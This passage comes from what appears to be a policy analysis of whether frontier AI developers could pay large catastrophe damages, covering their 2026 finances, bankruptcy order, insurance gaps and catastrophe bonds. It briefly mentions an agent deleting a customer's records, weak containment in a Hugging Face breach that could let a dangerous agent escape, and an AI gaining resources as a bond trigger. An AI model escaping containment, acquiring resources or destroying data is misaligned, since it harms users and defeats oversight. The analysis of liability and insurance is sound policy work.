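In December 2025, Trout asked whether each frontier developer could survive a sudden $20 billion liability, using figures mostly from the first half of that year. Trout chose $20 billion as the most that insurers could feasibly cover, not as an estimate of the damage AI might cause. The largest property and liability policies pay out a few billion dollars, and a company that holds several might have cover in the low tens of billions.

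Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta passed easily, since each had assets and yearly revenues in the hundreds of billions. Smaller companies such as Mistral and Cohere would probably have gone bankrupt. Anthropic, which then had revenue of about $2 billion a year, might have gone bankrupt too unless it could raise money quickly. OpenAI's survival depended on whether its backers would invest more or rush to withdraw their money. Trout thought xAI was less exposed, because it controlled a large supercomputer and had the backing of Elon Musk, whose fortune was about $374 billion. But shareholders don't owe a company's damages, so victims would get some of Musk's money only if he decided to rescue the company.

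Trout concluded that a shortage of assets was not the industry's main problem, because most of the leading companies control far more than $20 billion. The race for market share seemed to distort their decisions more. That conclusion may be right for a $20 billion loss, but not necessarily for larger ones. A company with exactly $20 billion could pay for that loss in full, but for only 4% of the $500 billion catastrophe in the earlier examples.

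### Anthropic's cash and commitments

Anthropic published its finances on 26 October 2026, when it filed for an initial public offering of its shares. *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026) reports that at the end of June the company had more cash than any non-bank company except Google and Berkshire Hathaway. Trout thought Anthropic might not be able to find $20 billion, but by this ranking it held more cash than Microsoft, Amazon or Meta.

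Anthropic probably has around $200 billion in cash and investments, against debts of only $6.2 billion. Drawing on the prospectus, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) counts $122 billion in cash and short-term investments before the IPO, while *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives $131 billion, out of $141 billion that the company had ever raised. The two figures may include different kinds of investment. The IPO in November raised another $79 billion before fees, from about 956 million shares sold at $83 each (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83*). Anthropic also took in slightly more cash than it spent in the first half of the year.

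However, Anthropic has promised to spend several times that much on computing:

| Who counted | Commitments | What the figure includes |
|---|---|---|
| Tully | $630 billion | Seven infrastructure contracts, 70% of them impossible to cancel |
| Kahn | $475 billion to $750 billion | At least $475 billion for cloud computing; the higher figure adds chip leases |
| Mowshowitz | About $800 billion | All computing commitments |
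| Ortutay | $900 billion | Leases and other signed deals, with $70 billion due within twelve months |

Ortutay's figure is about three weeks newer than the others, so it may include new deals as well as a broader set of old ones.

Anthropic's customers have made much weaker commitments. Many can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice, as Kahn (2026) explains in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. In June the company had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come. After a disaster, customers could stop paying within weeks, while Anthropic's computing bills continued for years.

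Anthropic could pay $20 billion from its cash without much trouble. It could also pay $100 billion, but it would have about $100 billion left and $70 billion of computing bills due within a year. After that, it would need its customers to stay, its suppliers to renegotiate or its investors to provide more money.

### OpenAI, SpaceX and the Chinese developers

OpenAI is still private and does not publish full accounts, so outsiders have to estimate its cash. In February 2026 it announced $110 billion of new investment from Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank (OpenAI, *Scaling AI for everyone*, 2026). *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company expects to burn $45 billion this year and another $40 billion in 2027. OpenAI may therefore have tens of billions left, depending on how much of the promised investment has arrived.

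A $20 billion judgment would equal about five months of OpenAI's current cash burn, and the entire amount it is now trying to raise from investors. Deutscher (2026) reported in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* that the company had raised $11 billion by early November, and Dina reported in December that it had given investors more time. Borrowing would be expensive because OpenAI has no credit rating from the major agencies. It could probably pay the $20 billion, but it would then need new money sooner, from investors who knew it had just lost a very large lawsuit.

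OpenAI's future bills are similar in size to Anthropic's. It told investors in February that computing would cost around $600 billion, but by July its estimate had risen to $856 billion, as Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*.

xAI now belongs to SpaceX, which is much richer. SpaceX raised $85.7 billion in its own IPO, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026). In the third quarter it made its first operating profit as a public company, as Gerut (2026) reported in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*. It also has rockets, satellites and data centres that it could sell or borrow against. But if SpaceX keeps the AI business in a separate subsidiary, victims may be able to reach only that subsidiary's assets.

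| Developer | Value in Trout's test | Value in late 2026 | Cash or recent fundraising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $60 billion | $1.4 trillion | About $200 billion in cash |
| OpenAI | $300 billion | $1.25 trillion, the price it is asking from investors | $110 billion announced in February; $11 billion more by November |
| xAI | $80 billion | Part of SpaceX, worth about $1.9 trillion | $85.7 billion from SpaceX's IPO in June |

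The Chinese companies that release open-weight models vary even more in how much they could pay. Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, had around $80 billion in cash and liquid investments in late 2025 and would pass Trout's test. Z.ai, which made the model that Hugging Face used to investigate its break-in, raised only about $560 million when it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund and does not publish accounts. A $1 billion judgment could bankrupt a small developer, if a foreign court could enforce it at all. The victims would then not be paid in full, and the danger would remain because people would still have copies of the developer's models.

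### What BP and PG&E managed to pay

Two industrial disasters give some idea of how much a large company can pay. In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 people and started an oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. BP, which was responsible for the well, lost more than half of its market value in about ten weeks. It suspended its dividend, sold tens of billions of dollars of assets and promised to pay $20 billion into a compensation fund over three and a half years. By 2018 BP put the total cost at about $65 billion, roughly four times its 2009 profit, with some payments due into the 2030s.

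BP could pay because it had time, its other oil fields still made money, and the spill did not make those fields less valuable to buyers. Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta resemble BP in that most of their profit comes from advertising, software, shopping and cloud services. If each could also spend four times its 2025 profit, Meta could pay about $240 billion and Alphabet about $530 billion, with the other two in between. These are rough ceilings, because the companies are spending much of their profit on data centres. Still, they suggest that all four could pay a $100 billion award over several years, while only Alphabet might be able to pay $500 billion.

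PG&E, a California electricity company, is a less comforting example. Its power lines started several wildfires in 2017 and 2018, including the Camp Fire, which killed 85 people. The company was worth about $36 billion before the first fire. In mid-January 2019, facing more than $30 billion in possible claims, it announced that it would file for bankruptcy, and its value briefly fell below $4 billion.

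PG&E agreed to put $13.5 billion into a trust for victims of the fires it had caused. Half of this was in its own shares, so the victims' compensation depended partly on its share price. Insurers that had already paid out on burnt homes settled for $11 billion, all in cash. By late 2024, more than five years after the bankruptcy filing, the trust had paid victims about 70% of what it had decided they were owed.

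Those shares had value because California still needed electricity and PG&E had a monopoly over most of its territory. Anthropic's and OpenAI's customers, by contrast, can switch to a competitor in an afternoon, and after a catastrophe the government might order a developer to shut down the model that earned most of its revenue.

### Who comes first in a bankruptcy

American bankruptcy law sets the order in which creditors are paid. Secured lenders take the property the company pledged to them. The costs of the bankruptcy come next, followed by certain wages and taxes. Injured people usually come after all of these and share whatever remains with suppliers, unsecured bondholders and other ordinary creditors. Punitive damages rank lower still in a liquidation, and shareholders come last.

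For a frontier developer, the largest of the other creditors could be the companies that provide its computing power. A bankrupt company can walk away from a contract, but the supplier can then claim damages for the broken promise. Suppose that Anthropic, with $200 billion of cash, owed victims $100 billion and went bankrupt after its customers left. By Tully's count, it has about $441 billion of contracts that it cannot cancel. The amount that suppliers could claim would depend on how much of the computing capacity they could sell to someone else:

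| Share of capacity that suppliers resell at the old price | Suppliers' claims | Paid on each dollar of claims | Victims receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | $0 | $1.00 | $100 billion |
| Half | $220 billion | 62 cents | $62 billion |
| None | $441 billion | 37 cents | $37 billion |

This calculation ignores legal fees, secured debts and the resale value of the company's other property. It also treats all the contracts alike, although bankruptcy law limits what a landlord can claim for a broken property lease. Even so, a company with twice as much cash as it owes its victims could leave them with well under half of what they are owed. The worst row is the most likely after a disaster that frightened customers away from AI in general, because suppliers would then struggle to find other buyers for the capacity.

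Amazon and Microsoft sell computing power to Anthropic, and Amazon has also invested in OpenAI. Shareholders would normally owe a developer's victims nothing, while suppliers would have their own claims against the developer. Some of the richest companies that fund or supply a frontier developer would therefore be competing with its victims for money.

The developer's other property may not add much. Trout points out that startups' assets are mostly algorithms, brands and the knowledge of their staff, which are hard to sell when a company fails. California does not enforce most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, so the staff can leave at once. Within days of the board dismissing Sam Altman in 2023, more than 700 OpenAI employees threatened to leave. Developers often don't own the computers they use. OpenAI spent only $46 million on buildings and equipment in one quarter,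 according to *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look* (Dina, 2026), and Anthropic spent $482 million in the first half of 2026.

Tully reports that Anthropic has begun to buy some of its own chips, which are easier to sell than know-how. But both companies plan to borrow more, and if they pledge the chips to their lenders, the victims will gain nothing from them. The most valuable asset would be the model itself, but a bankruptcy judge would be very reluctant to auction the weights of a model that had just caused a catastrophe.

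### How quickly investors can change their minds

A company worth more than a trillion dollars could try to pay $100 billion by selling new shares, but their price would depend on what investors expected after the disaster. If Anthropic's value fell by 55%, about as much as BP's did, to $630 billion, it would have to give new investors about 14% of the company in return for $100 billion. If its value fell by 90%, as PG&E's did at its lowest point, to $140 billion, they would want about 42%. Investors might also refuse at any price, because their money would go straight to the victims and the company might need more within months.

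These conditions can change within weeks, as they did in the autumn of 2026. In late October, Tully reported that people expected Anthropic to list at $1.8 trillion to $2 trillion. It listed at $1.5 trillion on 19 November and was worth $1.4 trillion two weeks later. That was at least $400 billion less than people had expected five weeks earlier, a difference larger than most estimates of what any court has ever made a company pay. Ortutay reports that several technology companies withdrew their IPO plans and that borrowing became more expensive.

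Developers could also raise large sums from investors, but not reliably. On 17 November, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) set out a plan to sell about 801 million shares at $70 to $78 each, which would have raised around $59 billion. The next day the company sold more shares than planned, at a higher price, and raised $20 billion more. OpenAI announced $110 billion of investment in February but was struggling to raise $20 billion by December, and two of its investors told the *Financial Times* that it might have to list at a lower valuation than it wanted.

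None of this followed an AI catastrophe. If one happened, the developer would probably need money when AI shares were falling everywhere, and the investors most likely to rescue it would be losing money too. Nvidia, Amazon and SoftBank, which provided the February investment in OpenAI, all have large financial stakes in AI.

### From $1 billion to $1 trillion

Comparing these resources with the losses from a deadly disaster requires a dollar value for each death. The US Department of Transportation uses $13.7 million, in 2024 prices, when it decides whether a safety measure is worth its cost. The figure is based on how much people will pay for a slightly lower risk of dying, or how much extra pay they will accept for a slightly higher one. Compensation is usually much lower. The federal fund for victims of the September 11 attacks paid families an average of about $2 million for each death.

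The difference matters for deterrence. If courts awarded $2 million for a death that society valued at $13.7 million, a developer that paid every award in full would still pay for only about 15% of the harm. The table shows how many deaths would add up to each loss at each of these values, assuming no other damage.

| Loss | Deaths at $13.7 million each | Deaths at $2 million each | Who could probably pay in full |
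|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 73 | 500 | All the large American developers and Alibaba, but not many startups |
| $20 billion | 1,460 | 10,000 | Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, Anthropic, SpaceX and Alibaba; OpenAI if it could soon raise more |
| $100 billion | 7,300 | 50,000 | Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta over several years; Anthropic if its customers stayed; SpaceX if it could sell shares |
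| $1 trillion or more | 73,000 or more | 500,000 or more | Nobody |

The assumption that developers can pay has become much stronger since 2025 for losses of up to about $20 billion. That range covers nearly every harm AI has caused so far, and probably a serious cyberattack or a financial fraud on a national scale. Anthropic was a doubtful case and is now one of the safest, and xAI now has a much richer owner. The assumption is now weakest for smaller companies, including some that release open-weight models that people can use for the same attacks.

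For a $100 billion loss, the answer differs for compensation and deterrence. Victims need cash, and any company whose business depends on a single family of models might not be able to pay them in full. Deterrence, however, depends on everything that shareholders can lose. In the earlier example, a developer under strict liability needed at least $75 billion to lose before the $150 million precaution was worth taking, or $150 billion if courts held it liable only half the time. Anthropic's entire value in Trout's test was less than either amount. Its cash alone now covers both, as does OpenAI's market value, although OpenAI's cash probably doesn't.

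Developers still could not come close to paying for the catastrophes that most worry liability's supporters. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic itself doubts whether the insurance industry could cover such a catastrophe. Covid-19 killed about 1.2 million Americans. An engineered pandemic with the same death toll would cost about $16 trillion in lives alone, using the Department of Transportation's dollar value for a life. Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX together are worth about $4.6 trillion, less than a third of that, and they would be worth far less by the time anyone sued.

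## Can private insurance cover the shortfall?

A strictly liable developer worth $50 billion has no financial reason to buy the $150 million precaution, which pays for itself only if the developer has at least $75 billion to lose. An insurer could pay some of the damages that the developer can't. It could also act as a private regulator, because it would lose its own money if a customer were careless. But insurance can also weaken a developer's incentive to take precautions, because the developer has less to lose in a lawsuit.

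### How insurance changes a developer's incentives

An insurer can charge a careless company more, inspect it, require safeguards, make it pay a deductible on every loss, or refuse to cover it. American fire insurers went further and founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896. CSIS, a Washington think tank, reports in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) that state and local governments nearly always adopt the association's model codes as law.

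Refusing to insure an activity can be a very effective way to curb it when insurance is required. In 2012 the United States and its European allies cut off liability insurance for tankers carrying Iranian crude. Nearly all major oil ports require that insurance, so shipowners stopped taking the oil and Iran's exports fell sharply. Frontier developers face no such requirement, so a developer that an insurer turns away can carry on uninsured.

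Moral hazard pulls the other way, since a company takes less care when someone else bears the loss. Let C be the amount of cover, and let s be the fall in the premium for every dollar that a precaution saves the insurer in expected claims. If the insurer ignores the precaution, s is 0. If it passes on the whole saving, s is 1. For a developer that courts always hold liable, the yearly gain from the precaution is:

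loss within the cover: Δp × s × H

loss larger than the cover and assets together: Δp × (A + s × C)

A precaution that cuts the yearly chance of a $20 billion loss from 1% to 0.5% is worth $100 million a year to society.

| Insurance | Yearly gain to a developer with $2 billion | Yearly gain to a developer with $200 billion |
|---|---|---|
| None | $10 million | $100 million |
| Full cover; premium ignores the precaution | $0 | $0 |
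| Full cover; premium falls by half the insurer's saving | $50 million | $50 million |
| Full cover; premium falls by the whole saving | $100 million | $100 million |

Insurance makes the small developer more careful if the insurer passes on more than a tenth of what the precaution saves it. The rich developer could have paid the $20 billion anyway, so in this simple model insurance can only weaken its incentive. A $1 billion deductible would preserve a small incentive for either developer, worth $5 million a year, even if the insurer ignored the precaution.

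Trout uses the term "net regulatory effect" for when an insurer's efforts to reduce losses outweigh moral hazard. This can happen only if companies would otherwise take too little care and the insurer puts enough effort into pricing, inspection and enforcement to correct that. Trout expects insurance to help most with catastrophes that hurt bystanders, where market discipline is weakest.

A shortage of money is only one reason a developer might take too little care. It might also underestimate the danger. Suppose the managers of the $200 billion developer believe that the danger is a tenth of its true size. They will value the precaution at $10 million a year. An insurer with a better estimate could set premiums that make the precaution worth $100 million a year to them. Trout thinks overconfidence is common among AI companies, which are young and often have venture-capital backing. An insurer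 might also pay for safety research that no single developer wants to fund because its rivals would benefit too. If the insurer covered all of them, the research would reduce the claims it paid for each.

In the model, insurance creates no moral hazard in the $500 billion catastrophe for a developer with less than $480 billion, because the developer loses everything even with $20 billion of cover, the ceiling in Trout's test. The cover still encourages precaution through the premium. If the insurer passes on its whole saving, the $150 million precaution lowers the premium by $40 million a year. The developer then needs $55 billion of its own assets, instead of $75 billion, before the precaution is worth buying.

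Insurance does not solve the problem of tracing harm to a developer, because the insurer pays only if its customer is held liable. If courts hold developers liable half the time, the insurer's expected claims halve, and so do its savings from a precaution. With $20 billion of cover, the developer with $100 billion and a 50% chance of liability would gain $120 million a year from the precaution, which is still too little to make the precaution worth buying.

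### What a developer can buy in 2026

No standard policy covers everything an AI model might do. A claim could fall under several policies, or between them.

| Policy | What it normally covers | A possible AI claim | A common gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| General liability | Injury to other people and damage to their property | A chatbot's advice injures someone | Purely financial loss; AI exclusions |
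| Technology errors and omissions | Customers' losses when a product or service fails | An agent deletes a customer's records | Bodily injury |
| Cyber | The costs of a security breach, including some claims by others | A criminal steals customers' conversations from the developer | An attack by the developer's own agent on somebody else |
| Directors and officers | Claims against a company's leaders, often by its shareholders | Investors sue after a disaster cuts the share price | Compensation for the disaster's victims |

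Each policy has a limit for a single claim and usually another for the year. With limits of $10 million and $20 million, an insurer would pay no more than two $10 million claims in a year. One fault in a widely used model could cause thousands of injuries, and if the policy groups them into a single claim, all the victims must share $10 million. Under many of these policies, the developer's legal fees also come out of the limit.

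Insurers normally exclude harm that the customer intended, and most exclude war. Since 2023 Lloyd's, the London insurance market, has also required its cyber insurers to exclude the most damaging attacks by states. If a developer's model helped a foreign government shut down a power grid, the developer's cyber insurer might therefore pay nothing.

Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, added optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The broadest removes general-liability cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" (which includes defamation) if the harm arises out of generative AI. Another removes cover only for personal and advertising injury.

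Many insurers are at least preparing to exclude AI from their policies. CSIS counts more than 60 property and casualty insurers that filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and cites a news report that state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests from subsidiaries of large insurers. Older policies generally don't mention AI, so they may cover AI-related losses until the customer renews. Insurers don't have to use an exclusion once it is approved, so the number of filings doesn't measure how many customers have lost cover.

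The exclusions may hurt deployers most, because few of them could pay a large award. In the hospital attack, the deployer was worth $5 million, so a $25 million policy would have let it pay half of the hospital's $60 million loss. With an AI exclusion, the hospital would have to seek nearly all of the $60 million from the developer. That might make the developer more careful if a court held it jointly liable. If the court didn't, the hospital would bear that part of the loss itself.

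Some insurers are entering the market for AI cover. Ross (2026) reported for S&P Global that Testudo, a start-up with backing from Lloyd's, was offering AI cover while traditional insurers retreated. CFC, a specialist insurer, added explicit AI cover to seven of its product lines in June. Munich Re has evaluated an AI mortgage-screening tool and insures its performance. But according to CSIS, specialist policies cover at most $25 million to $50 million per customer.

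The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had secured up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, although one person told the paper that the figure was much lower (Insurance Journal, 2025). Even $300 million is only 1.5% of the $20 billion in Trout's test. At that level of cover, the $150 million precaution would save the insurer $600,000 a year in expected claims from the $500 billion catastrophe. If the insurer passed on the whole saving in lower premiums, the discount would barely affect the developer's decision about whether to take the precaution.

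### Anthropic's disclosures and its copyright settlement

When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public, it warned investors that its current insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). A catastrophic AI incident might cause more harm than any single insurer, or perhaps even the whole industry, has the capacity to cover, according to the passage Nolan quotes. Anthropic also doubts insurers' expertise, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

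A company has a legal reason to mention every conceivable danger in its prospectus, since investors may sue if it omits one. Anthropic's warning is therefore weak evidence that a catastrophe is likely. It is better evidence about insurance, because Anthropic knows what its own policies cover and what insurers have refused to sell it.

The industry's size supports the warning. Reinsurers, the companies that insure other insurers, had a little over $700 billion of capital worldwide in 2025, and they need it for hurricanes, earthquakes and everything else they cover. A $500 billion AI catastrophe would use up most of that capital, and the $16 trillion pandemic would cost more than twenty times the total.

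Insurance has already fallen short in a much smaller case. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a class action by authors who accused it of downloading pirated copies of their books. Its insurance did not cover the full settlement, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds* reports that Anthropic was using its own resources to help fund the settlement in October 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI were then considering setting aside investors' money for future lawsuits, a form of self-insurance.

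The authors lost no money because of the gap in Anthropic's insurance, since the company could pay. The gap may even have helped deterrence, because shareholders bore a cost that an insurer would otherwise have covered. But $1.5 billion is less than 1% of the roughly $200 billion in cash that Anthropic now has. If insurers don't fully cover a loss of this size, a developer with $2 billion cannot count on them to cover a $20 billion loss.

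Sellers also reports that Anthropic has given some indemnities with no upper limit and that its directors' and officers' insurance is becoming more expensive. If its insurers won't cover those indemnities, Anthropic must pay them from the same assets that victims of an accident would need.

### What happened in cyber insurance

Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who study insurance and cybersecurity, doubt that more money from insurers would make developers safer. They base their argument in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025) on more than two decades of cyber insurance, during which insurers faced similar problems and did little to reduce their customers' risk.

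Cyber insurers' problems began with a lack of data. Companies rarely had to report an attack unless criminals had taken personal information, and reporting one could invite lawsuits. Insurers started by covering data breaches because they could count them. Crashes of AI-driven cars are also easy to count, but a company attacked with AI-written malware may never learn that a model was involved. Its insurer then records an ordinary cyberattack and leaves the loss out of the data on AI risk.

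Even good records went out of date as attackers changed their methods. Ransomware claims surged in 2019 and 2020, and insurers doubled or tripled many customers' premiums. CyberCube's *Cyber Insurance in the Age of Claude Mythos* reports that American insurers' loss ratios rose by an average of 30 points in 2019, meaning claims took another 30 cents of every premium dollar. CyberCube sells risk models to insurers, so it benefits when they worry about change, but the figure comes from the insurance regulators' association.

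Insurers also struggled to tell a well-protected company from a badly protected one. They relied on long questionnaires, in which a customer might truthfully report using encryption without revealing that the encryption was poorly set up. Closer inspections would have cost money and annoyed customers, who could go to a less demanding competitor. Most insurers therefore set premiums by revenue or industry. In the terms used above, s was close to zero, and companies had little reason to spend more on security.

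Insurers also didn't know which safeguards to demand. The lawyers they sent to manage a breach sometimes kept details out of the records, in case a later claimant obtained them. This protected the customer in court but left the insurer without evidence about which precautions had failed. The same practice in AI would lower q, the chance of liability, as well as s. A developer could then be less likely to be sued, without being under any more pressure to prevent the next accident.

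Finally, one failure could hit thousands of customers at once, because so many companies depend on Windows or Amazon's cloud. Insurers responded by offering limited cover with high deductibles, but they still face that problem. Insurance Business' *Can cyber insurance survive the Mythos shock?* quotes Jeff Kulikowski of Westfield Specialty, a cyber insurer, as saying that AI is making the company reconsider its own models and even what business it takes on. A handful of AI models now support a huge number of products, so a fault in one could also hit thousands of customers at once.

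CSIS gives insurers more credit, arguing that they determined corporate cybersecurity practice far more than Congress did, although it agrees that they never developed a good way to verify it. Both accounts can be true, because an insurer can make every customer adopt a safeguard without knowing whether it prevents many losses. Schwarcz and Wolff mostly describe how insurers worked and do not compare insured companies with similar uninsured ones, so their evidence is less informative about the size of the effect than the studies of Texas drillers and chemical plants.

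### Why a frontier developer might be easier to inspect

A small business might pay $2,000 a year for cyber cover, which wouldn't buy many hours of an expert's time. If a frontier developer had a $20 billion policy and the yearly chance of a full payout were 0.4%, the premium would have to be at least $80 million to cover expected claims, so the insurer could afford to keep a team of engineers at the laboratory all year. Unlike a claimant, the team could demand access to logs and safety tests before anything had gone wrong.

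Trout also tries to remove the pressure to keep inspections light. Trout recommends a specialised insurer, ideally a mutual (one that its customers own), with a monopoly on catastrophic cover for the major developers. A developer that disliked the inspectors couldn't then take its business elsewhere. Trout doubts that such an insurer would form on its own and wants the government to require the cover.

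Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, could profit from such a requirement, which creates a conflict of interest. According to the article, the company did not pay for the research. The article's proposal could also hurt the company, because any insurer outside the monopoly would have less to sell.

Nuclear power is the most useful precedent for insuring a risk with no record of losses. American insurers began covering reactors in 1957, before any commercial reactor had melted down, and have long employed engineers to inspect the reactors they cover. However, a federal agency licenses and inspects the same reactors, so it is hard to separate the insurers' effect on safety from the government's. Reactors also change slowly, while an AI developer may replace its best model several times between annual inspections. After almost seventy years, private nuclear insurers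 provide only about $500 million of liability cover per site.

Terrorism and pandemics, which Trout also examines, are less encouraging examples. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, insurers largely stopped covering terrorism until the government agreed to share the cost. Many business policies had excluded viruses for years before Covid-19. Insurers that enter the AI market while losses are small may leave after the first large loss, or raise their prices beyond what developers can afford.

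The small number of frontier developers also makes it harder to spread the risk. A car insurer covers so many drivers that it can predict next year's claims quite well, but a frontier insurer might have six customers. If it sold five of them $20 billion of cover each, and thieves used the same weakness to steal all five companies' models, it could owe $100 billion. That is close to what insurers worldwide have paid for natural disasters in some recent years.

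### Compulsory insurance instead of hired auditors

Several American lawmakers prefer to have private auditors check developers. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the House in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed "independent verification organisations" to audit how they manage risk. Connecticut has passed a pilot scheme that allows up to five such organisations, whose certificates would help a company in court but not protect it completely. California's SB 813, which failed, would have gone further by shielding certified developers from tort claims.

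Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, objects that developers would usually choose and pay the auditors. Banks had a similar arrangement with credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, and could shop around for the best rating for their securities. A government could withdraw an auditor's licence for being too lenient, but it would need experts who could check the auditor's judgment, and the scheme exists because governments have too few of them.

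Weil would make developers buy liability insurance. An insurer that approved an unsafe developer would lose money when somebody sued. The government would set the minimum coverage and check that insurers could pay claims, but would not decide which models were safe. Weil points to Underwriters Laboratories, which fire insurers backed in 1894 because they needed honest tests of electrical equipment. Manufacturers pay for its tests today, but he thinks this works because the people who buy a product are usually the ones it might hurt. That is not true of frontier AI, which can hurt bystanders.

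CSIS also wants governments to license independent verifiers, mainly because insurers can't currently see how their customers use AI. Its proposal is compatible with Weil's if the insurer hires the verifier. A verifier who answers to the developer may lose business by being too strict, but insurers stop hiring verifiers who are too lenient.

Compulsory cover would also stop developers from underinsuring, which better inspection cannot do. Like Shavell's man with $30,000, a developer with $2 billion has little reason to insure fully against the $20 billion loss in the earlier example. Full cover would cost it $200 million a year at a fair price.

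Weil responds to doubts about pricing by arguing that insurers covered satellites before any had been lost. For AI, insurers could start with what they can observe, such as a model's training compute, safety tests and users, and would charge more where the evidence was thin. Weil's proposed policies would cover the whole company for a year, and a major change, such as a new frontier training run or the release of a model's weights, would trigger a new assessment.

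The extra charge could have a large effect on whether developers take precautions. Suppose an insurer charges five times its expected claims because it distrusts its own estimate. On a $20 billion policy, with the $500 billion catastrophe as the only risk, the premium would be $400 million a year. If the insurer believed that the $150 million precaution halved the chance of catastrophe, the premium would fall to $200 million. The saving would exceed the cost of the precaution, so even a developer with almost no assets would buy it.

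That result depends entirely on the insurer recognising that the risk has fallen. Cyber insurers also had their own money at stake, but most still based their premiums on revenue. Weil accepts that bearing the risk is not enough, and that insurers do the job well only when the law ensures they have enough capital at stake and leaves the customer with part of the loss. Trout adds that the law should not let a developer meet the requirement with a pure captive, which is an insurer the developer owns. The money in a captive is still the developer's, and nobody outside the company would have a reason to check on it.

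Trout would require insurance only for catastrophes, with high coverage limits. Trout considers a broad mandate with low limits worse because it would produce many policies for routine harms that developers can already pay for, where moral hazard is strongest and extra care is least needed.

Weil concedes that the premium would not reflect the most extreme risks. An insurer with a $20 billion limit loses the same amount whether the harm is $20 billion or $5 trillion, so it has no more reason than a hired auditor to worry about the difference. He would require insurers to disclose their risk assessments, hold them accountable for false ones, and leave public officials to oversee the risks that premiums do not reflect.

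He also hopes that precautions against insurable losses will prevent many of the larger ones. The Hugging Face breach partly supports this, since the weak containment behind it could also let a more dangerous agent escape. But the precautions may be worth far more for preventing a catastrophe than for preventing insurable losses. If weak containment has a 10% yearly chance of causing a $10 million claim, fixing it saves the insurer at most $1 million a year on average. And premiums for small accidents are unlikely to persuade a developer to delay a profitable model.

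Weil's declared affiliations are with universities and non-profits, but he has argued for AI liability for years, and compulsory insurance would address a leading objection to it.

### Selling the risk to investors

Investors have far more money than insurers do. In AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026), Reti and Weil suggest that developers use catastrophe bonds, which insurers already use to pass on the risk of hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors would put money into a separate company, which would hold it in safe assets, and the developer would pay them a high yearly return, called a coupon. If an AI disaster met the bond's agreed terms, some or all of the money would go towards paying for the damage, and the investors would lose it.

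The bonds' coupon would depend partly on an independent index of each developer's safety practices, so more careful developers would pay less. Developers would have to publish risk information and accept outside audits. Laws could also make the bonds compulsory.

Reti and Weil guess that investors would expect to lose 2% of their money a year and would demand a coupon of 10% to 14%. If five laboratories each paid about $10 million a year, they could support $350 million to $500 million of cover in total, perhaps rising to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years. Even $5 billion would cover only 1% of the $500 billion catastrophe. If a laboratory persuaded the index's compilers that it had halved its risk, it might save about $5 million a year, enough for only a small safety measure.

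The information in a catastrophe bond's price might be more valuable than the cover the bond provides. People who give opinions on how dangerous a laboratory is seldom lose money by being wrong today, but a bond's coupon would reflect the judgment of investors who could. The coupon would be an imprecise measure of risk, however, because investors in other catastrophe bonds have typically received three to six times their expected loss. A 12% coupon could therefore mean that investors expect to lose 4% a year, or only 2% if they want more compensation for uncertainty. The difference between two laboratories' coupons would be easier to interpret than either coupon alone.

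If the bonds didn't sell at plausible prices, Reti and Weil would take that as a sign that the danger is greater than developers or regulators assume. But investors might also stay away because they don't trust the bonds' definition of a disaster, or because an AI catastrophe would also wreck their other investments. The price would also be a poor measure of the risk of human extinction, since nobody would be left to collect.

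The hardest part is deciding when the investors must pay. Reti and Weil compare three triggers:

| Trigger | Advantage | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| A court awards damages | Pays for harm that a court has traced to the developer | Victims and investors may wait for years |
| A measurable event, such as an AI gaining access to resources above a set level | Fast | The event may be a poor sign of a real catastrophe |
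| Total AI losses across the industry pass a set level | No need to identify the developer | A careful developer's bond pays for a careless rival's disaster |

They lean towards combining two triggers, so that a measurable technical failure would lock up the investors' money and a court's finding of liability would release it to victims. That would stop investors from withdrawing during the lawsuit, but victims would wait as long as before. Catastrophe bonds usually last about three years, and a dispute over which model caused a disaster could easily last longer, while the locked-up money earned little. Investors would demand a higher coupon for that risk, even from a developer with an excellent safety record.

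Someone also has to determine whether a measurable trigger has been met. In the Medicare and Philadelphia incidents, only the developer had the records that connected its model to the event, and finding them took weeks. A bond would give the developer a reason to search, because the payout would help with its legal bills. But the developer might still keep quiet, because admitting responsibility could cost it more than the bond would pay. If the attackers had used a downloaded model, there might be no records to search, and the investors would probably get their money back.

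## Would industry pooling or a government backstop preserve the incentive?

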